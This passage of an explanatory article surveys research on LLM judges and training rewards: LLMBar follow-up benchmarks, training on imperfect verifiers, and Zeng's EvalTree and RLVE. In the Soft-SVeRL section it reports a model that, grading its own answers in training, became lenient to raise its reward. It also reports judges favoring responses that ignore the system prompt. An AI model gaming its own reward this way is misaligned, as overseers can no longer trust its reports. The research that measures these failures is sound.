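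PREPAIR, in which the model analyzes each output alone before comparing them, had the best average, 1.7 points above the baseline. It gained 8.3 points on the Adversarial set but lost 2.2 on InstruSum. Zeng's combination of Rules, Metrics and Reference still did well on both LLMBar sets but did slightly worse than Rules alone on MT-Bench and InstruSum. Asking the model to compare the outputs aspect by aspect gave the best results on Natural and MT-Bench but almost the worst on Adversarial, perhaps because a polished wrong answer can win on several aspects, such as fluency, and lose on only one.

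The choice of model mattered far more. The 25 models ranked almost the same with the baseline prompt as they did on average over all 15 methods, with a rank correlation of 0.983. Weaker models tended to gain more from their best method. Llama 3 8B gained 8.7 points on average over the four datasets, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B gained 3.2. These gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best of 14 alternatives on each dataset, chosen after the results were known, and some of those methods will have come out best partly by luck.

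*ReIFE* also tested the rules on datasets other than LLMBar, which helps check the suspicion that they give away LLMBar's labeling standard. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the rules prompt scored 84.5% on LLMBar's Adversarial set, while the prompts from three popular leaderboards (Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval) scored 78.8%, 75.5% and 70.2%. On MT-Bench, whose labels record general preference, all three leaderboard prompts beat the rules by at least three points. But the rules won by about five points or more on InstruSum, whose labels Zeng's team had no part in making. So the rules seem to help models judge instruction following in general, but make them somewhat worse at predicting what people like.

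### Ranking many answers instead of choosing between two

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, argue that LLMBar and similar tests no longer resemble the job that judges do in training. Those tests mostly contain single requests with a narrow range of constraints, while real users have long conversations and developers add standing instructions, known as system prompts. They also argue that choosing between two outputs is too simple a test, because current training methods often rely on ranking a whole group of answers. Their third complaint, that no person checked the labels, does not apply to LLMBar. Zeng and colleagues had already named limited diversity and single-round requests as weaknesses.

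IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Each instruction has a checklist averaging about five constraints, and annotators or programs decided whether each response met each constraint. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. If response A meets constraints 1 and 2 and response B meets only constraint 3, the benchmark leaves them unranked, because ranking A higher for meeting more constraints would mean treating all constraints as equally important.

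In IF-RewardBench, all the responses to an instruction come from the same model, and the annotators removed pairs that differed much in style or writing quality. This is almost the reverse of LLMBar's Adversarial set, where differences in polish are meant to mislead the judge. A judge that fails on IF-RewardBench has usually overlooked a violation of the instruction.

Wen and colleagues measured rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an order unrelated to the right one. When the judges had the checklist, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 0.609. Human annotators reached 0.755. Without ties, those values would correspond to about 80% and 88% of pairs in the right order. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.525, and the best open model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.422. The judges were much better at recognizing satisfied constraints than violated ones. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 score, which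 falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.909 for satisfied constraints and 0.681 for violated ones.

Judges did worse when they had to compare responses without a checklist, and one group of items revealed a systematic error. In these items the system prompt and the user's request often conflict, and the correct response obeys the system prompt. Most judges preferred responses that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 on this group, so it mostly ranked the responses backward. When judges are wrong more than half the time in this way, a reward model trained on their verdicts could learn to favor ignoring the system prompt.

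### Current scores on LLMBar

Wen and colleagues also ran 15 judges on LLMBar's Adversarial set. For a practical comparison, they had each judge pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions, and annotators measured the share of constraints that the chosen answers met. The last two columns show results without a checklist.

| Judge | LLMBar Adversarial | IF-RewardBench (tau) | Constraints met by chosen answers |
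|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 0.513 | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 0.288 | 83.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 88.1% | 0.133 | 81.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.8% | 0.270 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 0.456 | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.1% | 0.041 | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 0.000 | 79.6% |

LLMBar no longer separates the strong judges. With 319 items, a score near 88% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the top five judges fall within it. Skywork ties with DeepSeek on LLMBar, but its tau on IF-RewardBench is less than half of DeepSeek's. The answers Skywork chose were also hardly better than those chosen by Qwen2.5 7B, which scores 27 points lower on LLMBar. Wen and colleagues found that IF-RewardBench predicts the quality of the chosen answers better than LLMBar does. Some of that advantage arises because they measured quality with the same kind of checklist they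 used to build their benchmark.

They describe LLMBar as "approaching saturation". The best scores have been level for some time, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had reached 88.6% in *ReIFE*, still below the 95% agreement between Zeng's annotators. Disputable labels, such as the one for the "Nickname" item, may account for part of the remaining gap. In at least one other test, recent judges' errors cluster on unclear cases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) recorded 53 errors for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a task of classifying answers by accuracy, 52 of them on items marked as ambiguous.

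Reasoning before the verdict now seems to help more often than it did in 2023. Switching reasoning off lowered GLM-4.6's tau on IF-RewardBench from 0.422 to 0.284 with the checklist, and from 0.270 to 0.253 without the checklist. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that reasoning models kept the same verdict about 91% of the time when researchers introduced biasing features, compared with about 85% for models without reasoning.

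Smaller judges still differ widely on LLMBar. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on about 100,000 example judgments, but the judges scored only 56.1% and 55.0% on the Adversarial set. The researchers then used the models' internal activations to estimate which verdicts were unreliable and focused further training on those, which raised the scores to 65.0% and 70.2%. Wen and colleagues got 78.7% from an ordinary Qwen3 8B. Their judge could reason before giving a verdict, while Xu and colleagues' judges had to answer immediately, which may explain why the ordinary 8B model beat even the larger of the two specially trained judges.

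### Training on imperfect judgments

The LLMBar paper did not train a model on a flawed judge's verdicts and then measure the result independently. Dash, Clavier and colleagues did this in 2026 at the AI company Cohere, in *Soft-SVeRL*. They had the model DeepSeek R1 turn about 56,000 instructions into checklists of yes-or-no questions. Cohere's Command R7B wrote responses, a separate verifier model answered the questions, and the share of "yes" answers became the reward. A response to a request for two book recommendations with five requirements would earn 0.8 if it left out only the authors' names.

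They then tested the trained model on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts graded by programs, so learning only to satisfy the verifier would not raise the score. Training with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier raised the score from 73.9% to 84.2%, and training with the larger GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 85.0%. Exact rule-based checks raised it to 88.9%, so the imperfect verifiers produced about 70% to 75% of the improvement that exact checks did.

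The quality of the judgments made a large difference. When the untrained Command R7B served as a fixed verifier, there was essentially no improvement, even with the same checklists. Poor checklists also limited the model's performance. At an earlier point in training, with GPT-OSS-20B as verifier, the score was 75.1% with checklists written by Command R7B, 82.4% with those from DeepSeek R1, and 85.9% with the true list of constraints. Breaking the task into questions helped the smaller verifier; when it judged each response as a whole, the score was only 80.8%. The larger verifier did about as well either way.

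These results are good evidence that a flaw in a judge does not always ruin the model that learns from it. But they cover only one fairly small model and constraints that a program can check, where a polished style offers little advantage, so they do not settle what would happen with a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answer.

In a variant closer to that case, Dash and colleagues let Command R7B grade its own responses while it trained. The model could raise its reward either by writing better answers or by approving more of them, and it became too lenient. Its IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps. The researchers stopped the decline by training the model on graded examples with known labels, taking several votes on each question, and penalizing generous grading. The best of these runs reached 77.0% after 100 steps, about three points above the starting model.

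## Zeng's later work on finding weaknesses and on rewards checked by programs

After LLMBar, Zeng worked on finding out what a particular model is bad at and on producing reliable training rewards in large quantities. *EvalTree*, his 2025 paper on finding weaknesses, still relies on a language model's judgment at several points. RLVE, the training method that followed, uses programs as verifiers instead.

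### How EvalTree finds weak spots

A benchmark score averages over very different items. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solves 75.1% of the items on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues wanted a method that would find such differences automatically and describe the weak areas in words. They call a list of these descriptions a weakness profile.

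EvalTree first has GPT-4o mini read each benchmark item with its reference solution and write a phrase naming the skill the item requires. An embedding model turns the phrases into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups items with similar phrases. The algorithm tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the split whose groups are most distinct. It then divides each group the same way until no split produces distinct groups. The groups form a tree, with broad skills near the top, narrower ones below them, and single items at the ends of the branches. GPT-4o mini works upward from the bottom of the tree and summarizes the skills in each group's subgroups as a single phrase.

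To find a model's weaknesses, the developer chooses an accuracy threshold, and EvalTree tests whether the model's accuracy at each node of the tree is significantly below it. Accuracy has to be much lower at a small node than at a large one to meet this test. With a threshold of 40% and the paper's 5% significance level, accuracy is significantly below the threshold if the model got at most 3 items right at a node with 20 items (15%), or at most 13 right at a node with 50 (26%).

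EvalTree reports a node only if all its subgroups with at least 20 items also pass the test. For example, a model might do badly on algebra overall and fail at abstract algebra, but handle the four basic operations well. Reporting "algebra" as the weakness would be misleading, so the search continues down the tree. Zeng's team does not correct for running many tests at once, so some reported weaknesses could be due to chance. The team leaves users to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

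### Comparison with other methods

The team compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 items that the tested model failed and 50 that it solved, asks for 20 possible weaknesses, and keeps those where the tested model's accuracy is lowest. QualEval has a language model derive a flat list of 20 skills from the benchmark and assigns each item to two of them. On MATH and WildChat10K, a set of 10,000 real user requests, the tested models did worse in the areas EvalTree identified than in those the other methods identified.

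Low accuracy in the reported areas does not show whether a method missed other weaknesses, and nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. So Zeng and colleagues invented models with ten known ones. An imaginary model solves an item with probability

p × dᵐ,

where m is the number of planted weaknesses that the item involves. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the model solves 70% of items that involve none of the weaknesses, 14% of those that involve one, and about 3% of those that involve two. The table gives results for this setting on MATH, with each method reporting ten weaknesses. Precision measures how far the reported weaknesses fall within the planted ones, recall measures how much of the planted ones they cover, and F1 combines the two.

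| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.754 |
| TextDiff | 0.479 | 0.945 | 0.636 |
| QualEval | 0.349 | 0.998 | 0.518 |

QualEval's categories are so broad that they cover almost everything. One planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree identified those formulas as a weakness, while QualEval identified solving linear, polynomial and quadratic equations. EvalTree's answer would be more useful to a developer. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH also cost about 20 times as much in language model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

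### Training on the weaknesses

Zeng's team then tested whether a weakness profile helps improve a model. They had GPT-4o mini write 128 new training problems and solutions for each of several strategies. For one strategy they asked for problems in general mathematics or data-science coding, and for each of the others they asked for problems aimed at the weaknesses that a particular method had found.

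Training on problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH, about 2.5 times the gain from general problems. The same approach raised DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science coding problems. In both cases, EvalTree's problems helped more than those based on TextDiff or QualEval.

These are large gains for 128 examples, but Zeng and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They tested two fairly small models, and the reported error ranges reflect variation between five training runs but not the choice of test items. The details of the tree may also matter less than the comparison suggests. A version with a different clustering algorithm scored 52.9% on MATH, slightly above the standard version, but did worse on DS-1000, at 33.4%.

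### Where EvalTree depends on a model's judgment

GPT-4o mini names the skills, summarizes them, and writes the training problems. In the comparisons it also judges which test items involve a given weakness, so the F1 scores partly measure agreement with its judgments. TextDiff uses the same judgments to select its weaknesses, which the team acknowledges is an advantage for TextDiff, so the setup does not obviously favor EvalTree.

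GPT-4o mini is also the judge on WildChat10K. It compares answers from two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and judges each pair in both orders, a precaution for which the team cites LLMBar. But its prompt is close to LLMBar's plain prompt, without the rules, and judging in both orders does not remove a bias toward polished answers. A weakness that EvalTree finds on WildChat10K could therefore be a kind of request on which GPT-4o mini rates the model lower for its style. The significance test also counts the two verdicts on a pair as separate trials. These verdicts will often agree for the same reason, so the test overstates the evidence. The MATH and DS-1000 scores avoid both problems because they record whether an answer was correct.

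### Votes on Chatbot Arena

EvalTree also revealed a problem with human judges. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 of its instructions and ranked 64 models at every node. At a node about communication in "diverse and sensitive contexts", the small models Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

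OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the instructions at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. The team then looked at pairs in which the tool flagged only one answer as toxic, often because the other was a refusal. Across the whole site, voters preferred the toxic answer in 50.9% of such pairs and the non-toxic one in about 28%, with ties making up the rest. At this node, they preferred the toxic answer in 86.8% of such pairs.

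The last figure may rest on very few votes, since it matches 33 out of 38 pairs and the share with ties added, 97.4%, matches 37 out of 38. The site-wide figures support the same conclusion less dramatically.

Zeng and colleagues call this a flaw in the evaluation because developers train models to refuse such requests. Whether the votes are wrong depends on what they are supposed to measure. A voter who asks for something offensive and prefers the model that supplies it may be judging instruction following accurately. LLMBar's rules also put carrying out the instruction ahead of harmlessness. The problem is that the site combines these votes with votes about correctness and style into one ranking, so refusing can lower a model's rank.

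### Rewards that come from a program

In November 2025, Zeng and 16 co-authors released RLVE (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments). Zeng is one of four equal first authors, and the paper appeared at the 2026 ICML conference. It cites *EvalTree* as an example of fitting training data to a model's abilities but does not present RLVE as a response to LLMBar. In his February 2026 talk, Zeng described the goal as "scaling supervision" at the limit of what a model can do, a limit that moves as the model improves.

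An environment in RLVE has three parts,

E = (I, P, R).

I is a text template for a problem, P is a program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty level, and R is a verifier that checks the model's answer and returns a reward between −1 and 1. In the sorting environment, the template asks the model to put a list of numbers in ascending order. P makes lists of about 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. R gives −1 for an answer it cannot parse as a list and −0.5 for a list of the wrong length. Otherwise the reward is (x/N)¹⁰, where x of the N numbers are in the right place. With eight out of ten in place, the reward is about 0.11.

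The sorting verifier has to sort the list itself, which is easy for a program. For harder problems, the researchers often relied on answers being much easier to check than to find. In the integration environment, the generator starts from the answer. If it picks F(x) = x sin x, a Python algebra package computes the derivative, sin x + x cos x, and the model must find a function with that derivative. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the given derivative, so it never has to integrate, and x sin x + 5 also passes. Integrating a random function instead would often fail, because many functions, such as exp(−x²), have no integral that can be written in elementary functions.

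The Sudoku environment works similarly. The generator takes a complete, valid grid, shuffles it in ways that keep it valid, and blanks out some cells. Solving the puzzle may take a long search, but for a standard 9 × 9 grid the verifier only checks 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes for repeated digits.

Zeng and his co-authors wrote 400 environments by hand, including ones for arithmetic, puzzles, optimization and graph problems. They adapted many from programming competitions, which Zeng knew well, having won a gold medal at China's national informatics olympiad in 2019.

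### Keeping the problems at the right difficulty

During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm reinforces those with higher rewards than the others. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail in the same way, there is nothing to reinforce. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and a set that is too hard wastes most of the computing time.

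RLVE adjusts the difficulty separately in each environment. It draws problems evenly from a range of difficulty levels, which at first contains only level 0. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the highest level in the range, RLVE checks its accuracy there and adds the next level if the accuracy is at least 90%. The counts reset to zero after each check, whatever the result. The range holds at most four levels, so adding a fifth removes the easiest. In this example, each check comes after exactly 128 attempts, so the model needs at least 116 correct answers to pass.

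| Highest level | Correct out of 128 | Accuracy | Range afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 93.8% | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 110 | 85.9% | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 117 | 91.4% | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 119 | 93.0% | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 116 | 90.6% | 1 to 4 |

The rule has no step for lowering the range if the model later gets worse at a task.

The team compared this rule with fixed ranges by training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and on multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the model soon mastered every problem and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, few problems were of useful difficulty, and the model learned less. A developer could pick a good fixed range for one task, but it would not suit 256 environments at once. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level reached in each varied from 0 to 12. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results than the adaptive rule for all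 four models tested, even though that range included every level the adaptive runs had used.

The researchers also trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Results improved with each increase. Even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so practice at one task, such as multiplication, evidently does not teach a model much about other kinds of reasoning.

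### How much RLVE improved models

The main test started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had largely stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. About 1,100 more GPU hours of training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours raised the average by 0.49 points.

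This is good evidence that skills learned in the environments carry over to other tests, since the team designed them as exercises, not copies of benchmark problems. But the comparison is between new problems and ones the model had little left to learn from, so another new dataset might also have helped.

A second experiment compares RLVE with a strong alternative, DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The starting model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, had had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. After the same number of steps, training with RLVE gave better results on coding, logic and two of the four mathematics benchmarks, and similar results on the other two, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. RLVE's mathematics results are more impressive than its lead in coding and logic, which is unsurprising because DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics.

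Zeng and his co-authors also describe RLVE as far cheaper than DeepMath-103K, which took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. They call the labor of writing 400 environments substantial but give no comparable figure for it. Both main experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a much larger model would gain.

### Who writes the programs

The team tried having leading language models write the environments but could not maintain quality without human help. The models struggled to write unambiguous problems, generate varied and valid ones, and build verifiers that handled every form an answer might take. They also often failed to find designs in which checking an answer is easier than solving the problem.

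Others have since tried to reduce this labor. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combines existing environments into new ones, using their input and output types to determine which fit together. Its definition requires each problem to have a unique answer, a stricter requirement than that of RLVE's integration environment. *AutoGym* (2026) generates environments for AI agents from a blueprint that fixes the valid solutions and the criteria for checking them before anything else is built. This order addresses a common failure of automatic generation, in which a model invents a task before it is known whether the task has a checkable solution.

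RLVE is the latest paper with Zeng as a first author in dblp's list, which runs to January 2026. His other co-authored papers include *Sheared LLaMA*, on making smaller models by pruning larger ones, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, *ThetaEvolve*, and *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open models.

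### What a program can't check

When a program verifies the answers, polished writing does not raise the reward. A program that checks LLMBar's cube item for the number 96 would always reject the well-written general formula. The program can still make mistakes, such as giving −1 to a correct answer in a format it cannot parse, but a developer can find and fix that kind of error in the code.

Unlike the cube item, most instructions in LLMBar are open-ended, and no short program can tell a good science project plan from a bad one. Zeng and his co-authors name creative writing and in-depth research as tasks that RLVE does not cover. Such tasks lack a verifier, and they also have no obvious scale of difficulty along which training could progress.

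A program can check only part of some instructions. It can confirm that a product description has exactly 23 words, but it would give full marks to 23 words of nonsense. To reward the quality of the description as well, a developer needs a person or an LLM judge.
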